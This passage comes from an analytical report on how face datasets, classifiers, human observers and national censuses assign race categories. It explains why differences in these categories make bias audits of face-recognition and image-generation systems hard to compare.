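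It is surprising to find the minimum there, because FairFace has separate labels for Latino and Middle Eastern people, so its White category should be narrower than one that has to include them. The photographs may be part of the explanation, since FairFace includes small faces from everyday pictures. Whatever the cause, when an audit reports a gap between White and Black faces, a change of dataset can change the White side of the comparison as well as the Black side.

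Some of the disagreement is consistently about the same people. BFW and RFW have several photographs of each person, so Khan and Fu could check whether the classifiers disagreed occasionally about everyone or persistently about certain people. Someone with 25 photographs gets 100 labels from the four classifiers, and if 90 of them are "White", that person's score is 0.9. In every category many people had very high scores, but a substantial number had low ones. The race assigned to people with low scores depends on which dataset the auditor uses, and a better photograph would not necessarily settle it.

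### Different rules or different faces

The classifiers might also disagree because each was trained on too few faces. To test this, Khan and Fu split each dataset into three parts with no faces in common and trained a classifier on each part. Each trio then labeled the faces in the other datasets. If small samples were the main problem, classifiers trained on a third of a dataset should agree less than the original four.

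| Faces from | Original four classifiers | BFW trio | FairFace trio | LAOFIW trio | RFW trio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFW | 0.673 | – | 0.700 | 0.626 | 0.823 |
| FairFace | 0.549 | 0.615 | – | 0.485 | 0.689 |
| LAOFIW | 0.709 | 0.754 | 0.819 | – | 0.754 |
| RFW | 0.727 | 0.774 | 0.828 | 0.636 | – |

In nine of the twelve comparisons, the trio agreed more than the original four did. All three exceptions involve LAOFIW, the smallest dataset, which left each classifier only about 3,300 faces. Khan and Fu conclude that the datasets follow conflicting rules for assigning race.

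The control makes sample size an unlikely explanation for most of the disagreement, but it doesn't prove that the rules conflict. The three parts of a dataset contain the same kind of photographs and lack the same kinds of people. If BFW has no Ethiopians, all three of its classifiers may make the same wrong guess about an Ethiopian face, and so agree without having learned any rule for that case. A cleaner test would have the labellers of all four datasets judge the same photographs.

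The distinction matters when repairing the datasets, because written definitions could fix conflicting rules but could not supply missing faces. For an auditor comparing two published scores, either problem alone makes the comparison unreliable.

### Eight ethnic groups

Khan and Fu then tested the classifiers on people whose ethnic group they knew. They chose two groups from each of four regions of the world, as far apart within each region as they could manage. They collected the pictures by hand from lists of public figures, from ethnic festivals and from travel photographers who had recorded the subject's ethnicity.

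| Group | Region | Faces | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | East Asia | 34 | 0.96 |
| Icelandic | Northern Europe | 27 | 0.94 |
| Gambian | West Africa | 46 | 0.89 |
| Bengali | Eastern South Asia | 47 | 0.70 |
| Ethiopian | East Africa | 49 | 0.58 |
| Sardinian | Southern Europe | 36 | 0.49 |
| Filipino | Southeast Asia | 32 | 0.47 |
| Balochi | Western South Asia | 27 | 0.35 |

In each pair, the classifiers agreed much more about one group than the other. Agreement was 0.49 higher for Koreans than for Filipinos, and 0.45 higher for Icelanders than for Sardinians. The smallest difference, between Gambians and Ethiopians, was 0.31. Agreement was lowest for the Balochi, who live mainly in Pakistan and Iran, which is roughly what one would expect for people on the edge of the "Indian" category.

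The samples are so small, at 27 to 36 faces per group, that a single face going from full agreement to an even split lowers kappa by about 0.03 if chance agreement is one in four. The order of Sardinians and Filipinos is therefore not meaningful, but the gap between Koreans and Filipinos would remain after quite a few such changes. A more serious worry is that the groups may differ in the kinds of pictures as well as in ethnicity, for example if one set contains politicians' portraits and another contains festival pictures.

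The missing labels may explain some of the low scores too. FairFace has a Southeast Asian category, which would suit Filipinos, but Khan and Fu had merged it with East Asian. The classifiers might have labeled some Balochi as Middle Eastern if they had had that option. The experiment shows that the four-label version of the scheme fits some peoples badly. It doesn't show how the full seven-category scheme would do, and it didn't test the Latino and Middle Eastern labels.

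### When high agreement is a warning

Khan and Fu suspect that the 0.78 for Black faces reflects a narrow range of Black faces in the datasets rather than a sounder category. "Black" is no easier to define than the other three categories, and the classifiers' agreement falls sharply when the faces are Ethiopian. Most of the African diaspora in the United States comes from West or Central Africa, so datasets that rely on American pictures may include few East Africans. An audit could then report equal accuracy for Black and White faces without having tested the system on anyone who looks Ethiopian.

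This is still a hypothesis, since Khan and Fu did not count the ethnic groups in the four datasets, but results from computer-generated faces are consistent with it. *SynPAIN* (2025) presents generated faces showing pain or no pain, and two people who labelled the faces by race reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.92. The two people who labelled pictures for Mucher and colleagues, whose prompts did not specify a race, reached only 0.786 on a related measure. One plausible reason for the difference is that a generator asked for a person of a given race draws a typical example, which is easy to label. The two studies also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

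Mucher and colleagues note that their score of 0.786 passes the accepted threshold for "substantial agreement", a convention from 1977. That threshold is 0.61, so even the 0.615 average for White faces would barely pass. The convention is a guide to how consistently people apply a label, not to whether the label covers the people it should.

### The two untested labels

Two recent studies include the Latino and Middle Eastern categories, but neither compares datasets as Khan and Fu did. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* reports a check on generated faces with six race categories, in which human raters were less accurate on Middle Eastern, Latino and Indian faces than on the rest. These groups were also poorly separated in the FairFace classifier's internal representations. The classifier learned from human labels, so this is not fully independent evidence.

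For each of seven labels, Girrbach and colleagues took a million pictures of people from real photographs whose captions contained a matching country name or ethnic term. Three vision-language models then labelled each person, and the team kept a picture only if all three gave the label that the caption suggested. They kept 33.5% of the pictures for Black and 2.7% for Latino. Captions are a crude guide, because a picture captioned "Mexico" may show a foreign tourist, but that problem affects every label to some degree.

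The team trained its own classifier on the surviving pictures. In testing, its recall was 91% for Latino faces, the same as for Black faces and higher than the 86% for East Asian faces. The test pictures had all passed the same filter, which had removed 97 of every 100 Latino candidates, so the high recall doesn't show that Latino faces are easy to classify. When two people labelled a separate sample of 648 images, White, Latino and Middle Eastern were among the labels they disagreed about most. The filter also removed one hard case completely. If a caption contained "Brazil" and the models classified the person as Black, the picture could not count as either Latino or Black.

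## How well race can be read from a face

Both software and people recognise some of the seven categories much better than others. On photographs from outside FairFace, the FairFace classifier's labels matched those of human labellers for 92.8% of White faces but only 24.7% of Latino faces. Human observers often fail to guess that someone identifies as Latino, and their guesses depend partly on where the observers grew up.

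### The FairFace classifier on new photographs

Kärkkäinen and Joo tested the classifier's race labels on the same tweets, news pictures and protest pictures that they used for gender. Their preprint gives its recall for each category:

| Category | Tweets | News | Protests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 89.9% | 94.9% | 93.5% | 92.8% |
| Black | 69.5% | 89.0% | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| East Asian | 70.5% | 88.6% | 70.2% | 76.4% |
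| Middle Eastern | 74.3% | 70.4% | 77.9% | 74.2% |
| Indian | 49.2% | 69.1% | 64.9% | 61.1% |
| Southeast Asian | 46.5% | 15.2% | 51.0% | 37.6% |
| Latino | 30.5% | 26.7% | 16.9% | 24.7% |

Mechanical Turk workers supplied the reference labels, so the table measures agreement with perceived race. Of the faces the workers labelled Latino, the classifier gave the same label to 24.7%. It might recognise a higher or lower share of people who identify as Latino.

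The classifier's average accuracy over all faces was 81.5%, but this figure is inflated because most of the faces were White. Judging from the preprint's separate figures for White and non-White faces, White people made up about 53% of the faces in the tweets, 69% in the news pictures and 65% in the protest pictures. If all seven categories counted equally, the accuracy would be 64.0%.

Most misclassified Southeast Asian faces are labeled East Asian, since recall is 88.3% when either label counts as correct. The very low figure for Southeast Asian faces in news pictures may also be based on few faces, as only about 2,500 of the 8,000 news faces were non-White.

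More training data helped some categories but not others. Kärkkäinen and Joo trained versions of the classifier on 9,000 images, 18,000 images and the full dataset. Recall for Middle Eastern faces rose from 54.4% to 62.5% and then to 74.2%, while recall for Latino faces fell from 28.1% to 27.9% and then to 24.7%. If the only problem were too few Latino faces, a training set about ten times as large should have helped. The workers' Latino labels may follow no consistent visual pattern, or the Latino people in the test pictures may look different from those in FairFace. The preprint's figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

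### The 90% figure

In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues report that the classifier was 90% accurate on race. This seems hard to reconcile with the table because the figure is for only four categories. They tested the classifier on the Chicago Face Database, a collection of studio portraits of volunteers, and used the race each volunteer reported as the reference. They started with five categories: White, Black, Asian, Indian and Latino. The classifier did much worse on Indian and Latino faces than on the rest, so they moved both groups and Middle Eastern into a category called "Others", which left the four categories used for the 90% figure.

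Merging categories removes errors without changing the classifier. If a classifier labels 100 Latino faces as 40 Latino, 20 Indian, 15 Middle Eastern and 25 White, its recall for those faces is 40%. When Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern are merged into "Others", recall rises to 75%, because a Latino face labeled Indian now counts as correct.

The portraits also leave parts of the seven-category scheme untested. The database has no Middle Eastern group, and *The India Face Set* (Lakshmi, Wittenbrink and colleagues, 2021) notes that the database's Asian volunteers are mostly Americans of East Asian ancestry. An auditor can therefore learn nothing from the 90% figure about Middle Eastern faces and little about Southeast Asian ones.

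Wei and colleagues also ran the classifier on generated faces, treating the race named in the prompt as the true one. It hardly ever confused Asian with White faces. But although White is the category with the best recall on photographs, the classifier recognised only 70% of the generated White faces as White when the prompt asked for a happy person, 72% for an angry one and 80% for a disgusted one.

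### Nineteen people and 300 generated faces

To find out whether the problem lay with the classifier, Wei and colleagues gave the same task to people. They recruited 19 volunteers through personal contacts and showed each of them 300 generated faces, 50 for each of six categories, with East and Southeast Asian combined. The raters did not see the prompts and gave their first impression by pressing one of seven buttons, one for each category and one for "other". Sessions averaged 15 minutes, or three seconds per face.

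The raters chose the race in the prompt for 97% of Black faces, 96% of Asian faces and 89% of White faces. They often confused Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern faces with one another. They labelled Middle Eastern faces as Indian more often than as Middle Eastern, and Latino faces as Middle Eastern almost as often as Latino.

The team then measured how far apart the groups lie inside the FairFace classifier. The classifier turns each face into a long list of numbers, so each group has a centre (the average of its faces) and a spread around it. The separation between groups i and j is the distance between their centres divided by their typical spread:

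$$S_{ij} = \frac{d(\mu_i,\mu_j)}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}(\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2)}}$$

Here μ is a group's centre, d is the distance between two centres, and σ measures how far a group's faces typically lie from their own centre. White, Black and Asian faces were 5.96 to 7.02 apart, while Middle Eastern, Latino and Indian faces were only 0.11 to 0.48 apart. If two equally common groups were bell curves of equal width on a line, the best possible rule would sort about 59% of faces correctly at a separation of 0.48, against 50% for guessing, and more than 99% at 5.96. These percentages are only a rough illustration, because the classifier compares faces in many dimensions.

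Wei and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that people and software cannot reliably tell the three groups apart by sight. All the faces came from image generators, and the team noticed that two of the generators drew "Indian" people who closely resembled their "Latino" ones. If a generator draws the same face for both prompts, a wrong answer doesn't show that the rater misread the face. The supplement also mentions "independently trained feature extractors" that have the same difficulty, but the only one it describes is the FairFace classifier.

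Results from other studies suggest that the difficulty varies with the pictures. On real photographs, the classifier agreed with crowd workers on 74.2% of Middle Eastern faces, which would be surprising if the group were indistinguishable from Indian and Latino people. *Embedding Arithmetic* generated portraits for the same six categories with a single model, FLUX, and the classifier labelled 92.8% of them correctly. The classifier often mistook Hispanic and Middle Eastern faces for Indian, so the study dropped both groups. But if the 92.8% covers six equally large groups, as the description suggests, recall for those two groups must have averaged at least 78%, even if all the errors fell in those two groups.

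That is about three times the classifier's Latino recall on photographs. The most likely reason is that FLUX draws a standard version of each group. The same groups are hard to classify in both sets of generated pictures, but an auditor could not apply either set's error rates to another generator.

### Perceived and self-identified race

Comparing perceived with self-identified race requires real people. In *What is socially constructed about race?*, Osanami Törngren, Nyström and Moriuchi (2026) showed 24 portraits from the Chicago Face Database to 80 students (37 in Sweden, 22 in Japan and 21 in the United States). The people in the portraits identified as Asian, Black, Latino or White. The students could also answer "Middle Eastern" or "Mixed". The table gives the share of answers that matched the person's self-identified race.

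| Students in | Asian faces | Black faces | Latino faces | White faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 87% | 55% | 33% | 96% |
| Sweden | 93% | 78% | 47% | 97% |
| United States | 92% | 81% | 52% | 93% |

Even the American students recognised Latino faces only about half the time. The most common mistakes were "Middle Eastern" (23% of answers in Japan, 42% in Sweden and 26% in the United States) and "Mixed" (16% to 25%). In Sweden and the United States, these shares and the matching answers add up to slightly more than 100%, so the figures are approximate. No portrait showed someone from either of these two extra categories, so every such answer counted as a mismatch. The students would probably have scored higher with only the four original options.

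Osanami Törngren and colleagues had also made the task easier by leaving out faces that earlier American raters considered atypical of their group. A random selection of Latino volunteers would probably have produced even fewer matches.

Observers who see people in person have more information than a portrait provides, but they also find some groups harder to classify. *Use of SOPARC to assess physical activity in parks* describes trained observers who counted Asian American, Latino and African American visitors. Their counts were reliable for all three groups, but they found it hardest to agree about Latinos. During training, they often argued about how to classify a possibly Latino person seen from a distance. This may be partly because visitors to parks in Asian American neighbourhoods were mostly Asian, which made agreement easy, while parks in Latino neighbourhoods had a more mixed public.

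The review *Use of race, ethnicity, and ancestry data in health research* reports that in one large American health survey, observer-identified race matched self-identified race for 98% of White and 96% of Black participants, but for only 35% of Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders. FairFace dropped Pacific Islanders for lack of pictures. More pictures alone might not have produced a usable category, because labellers would probably have put many Pacific Islanders in other categories.

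There is less evidence on people of mixed race. Ma, Kantner and Wittenbrink (2020), in *Chicago Face Database*, note that few studies of how observers categorise multiracial people use real multiracial faces, perhaps because suitable photographs were scarce, so they released portraits of 88 multiracial people, with ratings. Observers tend to disagree about which category an ambiguous face belongs to, which makes their errors harder to correct than if they all made the same mistake.

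Middle Eastern people are missing from most of these comparisons. The students in Japan, Sweden and the United States could choose "Middle Eastern" as a label, but none of the people they saw identified that way. The best evidence about this category therefore concerns perceived race or generated faces, and is of little use for estimating how often observers recognise people who identify as Middle Eastern.

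### Why observers disagree

Observers disagree partly because the boundaries between race categories aren't always visible in a face, a problem that practice can't fix. People on either side of the Mediterranean can look alike, as can people in eastern Iran and western Pakistan, and Latin Americans have ancestors from several continents.

The photograph can also make race harder to read. Lighting changes how dark a person's skin appears, and Kärkkäinen and Joo note that even one person's skin colour can vary over time. Some faces in FairFace are very small. Studio portraits avoid most of these problems. In the Chicago Face Database, for example, the volunteers all wear the same type of grey T-shirt and appear against a plain white background. Accuracy on such portraits is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on everyday pictures.

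Everyday pictures contain clues besides the face. One example from Girrbach and colleagues shows someone in a white robe and headscarf at a podium that bears the words "Dubai World Cup". An observer could choose "Middle Eastern" without looking at the face. Such clues may well make the label right more often, but the labeller has then recognised clothes or a place. The same person in a business suit might get a different label. This matters a good deal for an audit of generated pictures, because a prompt for a "farmer" or a "banker" also changes the clothes and the background.

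An observer's own background strongly affects how well they read race from a face. Lakshmi and colleagues photographed 142 people in India and combined their portraits with 142 portraits of White Americans. They asked 878 Indians and 900 White Americans, all recruited through Mechanical Turk, to judge the race of eight faces each. The options included "Indian Asian", "Hispanic/Latino" and "White/Caucasian". The Americans correctly identified the race of 85% of the White faces but only 45% of the Indian ones. The Indians correctly identified 80% of the Indian faces and 59% of the White ones.

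Lakshmi and colleagues think this happens because people find their own group more typical. On a scale from 1 to 5, a separate sample of Americans rated the Indian faces 3.04 for how typically Indian they looked, while Indians rated them 3.51. People recognise typical members of a category faster, such as a robin rather than an ostrich as a bird, and Americans may be familiar with only the more typical Indian faces. The volunteers came from several regions, including twelve from the Northeast, so they did not all match a single idea of what an Indian looks like.

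If Americans had labelled this collection for an audit, they could have put more than half of the Indian faces in other categories. FairFace's workers came from the same website, but Kärkkäinen and Joo's description of the labelling does not mention where those workers lived. An "Indian" label in FairFace may mean that the person looked Indian to Americans, to Indians or to some mixture of the two.

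Observers also seem more likely to choose groups they know from daily life. Osanami Törngren and colleagues suggest that Swedish students chose "Middle Eastern" so often because Syrians and Iraqis are a visible minority in Sweden. In Japan, where Brazilians are among the largest minorities, 22.5% of students' answers for Black faces were "Latino". This explanation is plausible but far from established, since only 22 students in Japan took part.

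A similar pattern appears in *The Israeli Face Database (IFD)*. For 42 faces, American raters' most common judgment was "probably American", and for 51, Israeli raters' most common judgment was "probably Jewish from Israel". Thirty-five faces were in both groups. The Israelis' most common ethnic label for 50 faces was "Middle Eastern", while the Americans' labels varied more. The same face can therefore be easier to classify for raters in one country than for raters in another.

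### Multimodal models as labellers

Many auditors now use vision-language models, also called multimodal models, to classify race. These models don't need retraining for a new list of categories, because the auditor can write the list into the question. They are not necessarily more accurate than older classifiers. On the portraits in *Embedding Arithmetic*, the vision-language model CLIP classified race correctly 84.8% of the time, compared with 88.4% for DeepFace, a collection of face-analysis models, and 92.8% for the FairFace classifier.

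Newer models can follow more detailed instructions. Girrbach and colleagues used three fairly small ones, InternVL3-2B, Phi-3.5-Vision and LLaVA-1.6-7B, to label the people in LAION-400M. They listed seven categories with examples, such as "Filipino, Thai, or Vietnamese" for Southeast Asian, and added an eighth option for unclear cases. They instructed the models to pick a race only if sure, and shuffled the options for each picture because an option's position in the list can affect a model's answer.

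The team then used the three models' joint answers to train a faster classifier for the whole collection. To check it, two people labelled 648 pictures. The classifier agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other, with an average kappa of 0.638 compared with 0.654. However, the team had picked the pictures so that each of the classifier's labels was well represented, and they acknowledge that this probably raised the agreement between the two people compared with other studies.

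A model that agrees closely with people also confuses the groups that they confuse. Besides mixing up White, Latino and Middle Eastern faces, the two people had trouble telling Black from Latino faces and Middle Eastern from South Asian faces, and the classifier's confusions were similar. A better model could imitate the average observer very closely, but it would still have to pick one label for a face that observers disagree about.

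For real people, other information can be more useful than the face. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research (2026)* reports a test on 1,000 American local officials whose race researchers had verified. Gemini 3.0 Flash received each official's name and city, but no photograph, and identified race correctly for about 90.4% of them. It did better than an earlier method that combined names with photographs. About 65% of the officials were White, so a program that always answered "White" would have scored about 65%. Gemini may also have memorized information about some of the officials from its training data. Even so, the result suggests that a face is not an especially good source of information about race. People in generated pictures have no surname or home town, so auditors of image generators cannot use those clues.

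### Discarding doubtful faces

Researchers often deal with disagreement by removing the faces that cause it. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also makes the test easier. Suppose 30 of 100 Latino faces look typical to most observers and 70 are ambiguous, and a model labels 95% of the typical faces and 40% of the ambiguous ones Latino. It would label about 57% of all 100 faces correctly. If researchers keep only the faces that three such models independently label Latino, about 30 faces remain, most of them typical, and a fourth model of the same quality would label about 87% of them correctly.

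| | Typical | Ambiguous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original faces | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Labelled Latino by one model | 28.5 | 28.0 | 56.5 |
| Kept after three models agree | 25.7 | 4.5 | 30.2 |
| Kept faces that the fourth model labels Latino | 24.4 | 1.8 | 26.2 |

The fourth model's recall rises from 56.5% on the original faces to 87% (26.2 out of 30.2) on the kept faces, although it is no better than the other three models. Its recall rises because typical faces make up 85% of the kept set, up from 30% of the original. Real models are trained on similar pictures and make similar mistakes, so their errors are not independent. The fourth model would then agree with the other three even more often, and its recall would look even better.

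Girrbach and colleagues used a stricter filter, which also required the caption to match. Only 26,809 Latino pictures passed, and the researchers wanted 25,000 per category, so nearly all of these pictures went into the dataset. Their classifier's 91% recall for Latino faces therefore can't be compared with the FairFace classifier's 24.7%, which was measured on pictures that did not have to pass such a filter.

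The filter also changes what the new classifier learns. If all three models associate "Latino" with brown skin and dark hair, the filter will remove many pictures of light-skinned Argentines. The classifier then learns from people who fit the models' stereotype, and a test on the same kind of people cannot expose the problem. Girrbach and colleagues collected 16,676 pictures on which the models disagreed with one another and with the caption, but left them out of the training data.

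Selecting typical faces can be reasonable in psychology. *Registered report*, a study of how people judge the trustworthiness of faces, used only portraits whose race earlier raters had recognised more than 60% of the time. The researchers wanted to study bias against other groups, and they expected less of it if raters couldn't tell that someone belonged to another group. An audit, however, is supposed to find out how a system treats everyone in a category, including people whom strangers find hard to place.

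Letting a labeller abstain has much the same effect as removing faces beforehand. The classifier that Girrbach and colleagues trained marked more than half of the people in LAION-400M as "unclear", which is often sensible for a small or blurred figure. When the team accepted only the classifier's most confident race labels, the labels became more precise, but the share of White people among them rose further, so the faces that dropped out were disproportionately those of other groups.

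## How national censuses divide the same people

Census offices can usually ask people their race instead of judging it from a face, but the answers they offer differ between countries. A woman from São Paulo whose grandparents came from Japan would choose *amarela* ("yellow") on the Brazilian form. In Canada she could tick both "Japanese" and "Latin American", and in England the closest option would be "any other Asian background". The French census would not ask about her race. FairFace's workers, who saw only a photograph, would probably have called her East Asian.

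### What seven countries ask

| Country and census | Subject of the question | More than one answer? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2020 | Hispanic origin, then race | Yes, for race |
| England and Wales, 2021 | Ethnic group | No, but the list includes "mixed" boxes |
| Canada, 2021 | Population group, and separately ethnic or cultural origin | Yes |
| Brazil, 2022 | Colour or race | No |
| South Africa, 2022 | Population group | No |
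| India, 2011 | Religion, language, and membership of a Scheduled Caste or Tribe | No race question |
| France, every year | Nationality and birthplace | No race question |

In most of these countries, one adult answers for everyone at the address, on a form or to an interviewer. Census figures are treated as self-identified race, but a relative answers for many people, including nearly all young children.

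The United Kingdom has no single list, because Scotland and Northern Ireland run their own censuses with somewhat different categories. Canada asks a quarter of households its population-group question. The question doesn't use the word "race", although its categories include White and Black alongside Chinese, Filipino, Korean and Arab. Indigenous people answer a separate question and skip this one.

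India's next census, which reaches its population stage in early 2027, will record everyone's caste but still not race, so FairFace's "Indian" category does not appear in India's statistics. French law tightly limits racial statistics, and the nearest thing there is an optional question, added in 2025, about where a person's parents were born.

The next table places each FairFace label in these schemes. The American column uses the federal standard of 2024, not the 2020 census form.

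| FairFace label | United States | England and Wales | Canada | Brazil | South Africa | India, France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | White | White | White | *Branca* (white) | White | None |
| Black | Black or African American | Black | Black | *Preta* (black), in part *parda* (brown) | Black African, in part Coloured | None |
| Indian | Asian | Asian: Indian, Pakistani or Bangladeshi | South Asian | None | Indian or Asian | None |
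| East Asian | Asian | Asian: Chinese or "other" | Chinese, Korean or Japanese | *Amarela* | Indian or Asian | None |
| Southeast Asian | Asian | Asian: "other" | Filipino or Southeast Asian | Unclear | Indian or Asian | None |
| Middle Eastern | Middle Eastern or North African | Arab, under "Other"; none for Turks or Iranians | Arab or West Asian | None | None | None |
| Latino | Hispanic or Latino | None | Latin American | None | None | None |

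Only the two North American schemes have a category that matches "Latino". Brazil, the largest country in Latin America, has no such category because it would cover nearly everyone.

The table also obscures groups for which FairFace has no label. In Brazil's 2022 census, the largest group was *parda* (brown or mixed), at 45.3% of the population. Another 10.2% chose *preta* (black). Brazilian law often combines the two as *negra*, so an auditor could defend either 10% or 56% as the Black share of Brazil's population. South Africa's Coloured population, 8.2% of the country, presents the same problem on a smaller scale.

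The same category name can cover different groups of people. The US Census Bureau doesn't normally count Brazilians as Hispanic, because its definition is based on Spanish culture or origin. In the surveys before and after 2020, it recoded nearly all Brazilians who called themselves Hispanic or Latino. A processing error left many of these answers unchanged in the 2020 survey, and the Pew Research Center later found that more than two-thirds of Brazilians in the United States had described themselves that way.

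### The American standard

American agencies take their categories from Statistical Policy Directive No. 15, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) first issued in 1977. The Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026) traces its history. The first version had four races (American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, and White) and a separate choice between Hispanic and non-Hispanic. A person of mixed descent went into the category "which most closely reflects the individual's recognition in his community", a criterion close to perceived race.

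In 1997 OMB split Pacific Islanders from Asians, let people choose several races, and made self-identification the preferred method, though an observer could still decide where that was more practical. Because Hispanic origin stayed a separate question, many Hispanic respondents found no race that suited them and ticked "some other race". Many people from the Middle East and North Africa, whom the standard classed as White, did the same. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection on Race* (2026) describes this problem as the main reason for the next revision.

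The Office of Management and Budget's *Revisions to OMB's Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024) replaced the 1997 version. It merges the separate race and ethnicity questions into one and adds "Middle Eastern or North African" as a separate category, which narrows "White" to people with origins in Europe. The seven minimum categories are now American Indian or Alaska Native, Asian, Black or African American, Hispanic or Latino, Middle Eastern or North African, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, and White. People may choose as many as apply, and agencies must normally also collect data on more detailed groups, such as Filipino or Lebanese.

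This brought the official list closer to FairFace, which already had Latino and Middle Eastern categories at the same level as White. The new definition of "Asian" also explicitly includes Central Asia, which settles one of FairFace's hard cases, how to classify Kazakhs.

### Its status in December 2026

In September 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (2025) confirmed that the 2024 standard's revisions "continue to be in effect", but gave agencies more time to comply. The final compliance date is now September 28, 2029, according to DCI Consulting's *Deadline for Federal Agencies to Adopt Changes to Race Categories Extended*. In March 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (2026) also gave agencies more time to submit their plans, until March 2027.

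It is much less certain whether agencies will ever use the new categories widely. New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) carried the first public confirmation that the administration was considering not using them. In May 2026, the Census Bureau reversed its plan to introduce them in the 2027 American Community Survey, the large yearly survey that supplies most American population shares between censuses. Talking Points Memo found the announcement in a supplement to a federal notice. The survey will keep the 1997 standards, which count Middle Eastern people as White.

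The 2030 census might not ask about race or ethnicity. In September the Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) proposed limits on demographic questions that would bar both topics from the census form, arguing that the count should be "colorblind". Every American census since the first in 1790 has included race in some form, according to NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026). The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026) reports that the public filed nearly 150,000 comments before November 2, most of them opposed. The proposal is not final. The bureau must send Congress its list of topics by April 1, 2027, and the exact questions a year later.

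Under this plan, the Census Bureau could still ask about race in the American Community Survey and could take race data from other government records, according to Contreras (2026) in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*. But the bureau has not explained how it would produce detailed census counts that way. Civil rights advocates object that officials would then decide a person's race, rather than the person. Auditors would find it harder to tell what the reference distribution measures, because a count built from old records mixes answers people gave on forms with different lists of categories, and perhaps some that a clerk filled in.

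### Three lists of seven

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. These audits also use seven race categories, but the categories differ from both FairFace's and the 2024 standard's. The city's rules take them from the EEO-1 report, a form on which most private employers with at least 100 employees count their workers by race and sex for the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC).

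| 2024 federal minimum list | EEO-1 and New York City | FairFace |
|---|---|---|
| White | White, including Middle Eastern | White |
| Middle Eastern or North African | – | Middle Eastern |
| Black or African American | Black or African American | Black |
| Hispanic or Latino | Hispanic or Latino | Latino |
| Asian | Asian | Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | American Indian or Alaska Native | – |
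| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander | – |
| – | Two or More Races | – |

Only White, Black and Latino appear as single categories on all three lists, and they cover different people on each. An Iranian American man is White on the EEO-1 form and Middle Eastern under the 2024 standard. A Black woman whose parents came from the Dominican Republic can choose both Black and Hispanic under the 2024 standard, but she counts only as Hispanic on the EEO-1 form because that category includes everyone of Hispanic origin regardless of race. In FairFace she would probably be Black, since the workers chose a single label based on her face.

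The way people are assigned to categories also differs. The EEOC tells employers to ask workers their race, but if a worker declines, the employer may use personnel records or judge by appearance. An EEO-1 report can therefore include some perceived race data along with self-identified data, and the totals don't separate the two.

New York's audits report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool passes 50 of 100 White applicants and 40 of 100 Asian applicants, and no group has a higher pass rate than White applicants, the ratio for Asian applicants is 0.8. The auditor may omit any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. This will often remove Native Americans and Pacific Islanders, the two groups that FairFace dropped because it had too few photographs of them.

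On July 21, 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the EEO-1 report, according to the law firm Proskauer's *EEOC Moves to End Demographic Reporting* (2026). Another law firm's note, Foley & Lardner's *EEOC Moves Forward with Proposal to End EEO-1 Reporting* (2026), stresses that employers must keep filing until a final rule appears. If the proposal succeeds, New York's rules will define their race categories by reference to a form that no longer exists. The city could write the categories into its own rules, but it would then have to decide whether to keep the old seven or adopt the newer ones.

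### "Asian" in Britain and America

British and American statistics both have an "Asian" category that includes people from India, China and the Philippines, but the populations in these similarly defined categories are very different. The British category has included Chinese people only since 2011, when the census office moved the Chinese box from "Other" to "Asian". The American column covers people who chose Asian as their only race, and its shares are approximate.

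| Group | England and Wales, 2021 | United States, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Indian | 34% | 22% |
| Pakistani and Bangladeshi | 40% | 4% |
| Chinese | 8% | 21% |
| All other Asian groups | 18% | 53% |

Most of the people in the last American row are Filipino, Vietnamese or Korean. Indians, Pakistanis and Bangladeshis make up 74% of Asians in England and Wales but only 26% in the United States. This fits everyday speech, in which British people usually associate "Asian" with South Asia and Americans usually associate it with East Asia.

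Suppose that a face-recognition program makes errors on 2% of Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi faces, 10% of all other Asian faces and 3% of White faces. On a test group that matches the British population, its error rate for "Asian" faces is 0.74 × 2% + 0.26 × 10%, or 4.1%. On a group that matches the American population, it is 0.26 × 2% + 0.74 × 10%, or 7.9%. Both auditors would correctly report the gap between Asian and White faces for the same program, but the British gap would be about 1 percentage point and the American gap about 5.

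Two government tests could easily be compared in this way. In December 2025 the British Home Office published the National Physical Laboratory's evaluation of the software that police use to search their national database of faces. At one setting, the software wrongly returned a match in 0.04% of searches for White subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. In the United States, *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), by Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested 189 algorithms. When the algorithms compared two photographs, false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for White ones.

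The British and American results can't be compared closely, although the Asian rate was also 100 times the White rate in the British test. That test ran one program, which searched a whole database, while the American ratio comes from many programs that compared faces in pairs. A different threshold for declaring a match would also change both results.

The word "Asian" would be a problem even without those differences. Grother and colleagues also sorted some of their photographs by country of birth, and East Asian faces were among those with the most false matches, though they had low rates with several algorithms from Chinese developers. An "Asian" average can therefore depend heavily on how many East Asians a test includes. British police have long separated the groups in the codes they use to describe a suspect's appearance, which have one entry for Asian, meaning South Asian, and another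 for Chinese, Japanese and Southeast Asian people.

Each test does support comparisons between its own groups. In both, Asian subjects had more false matches than White subjects under the same conditions. Comparing the sizes of the two gaps would require separate results for South, East and Southeast Asians, from the same software at the same threshold.

### The census as a reference distribution

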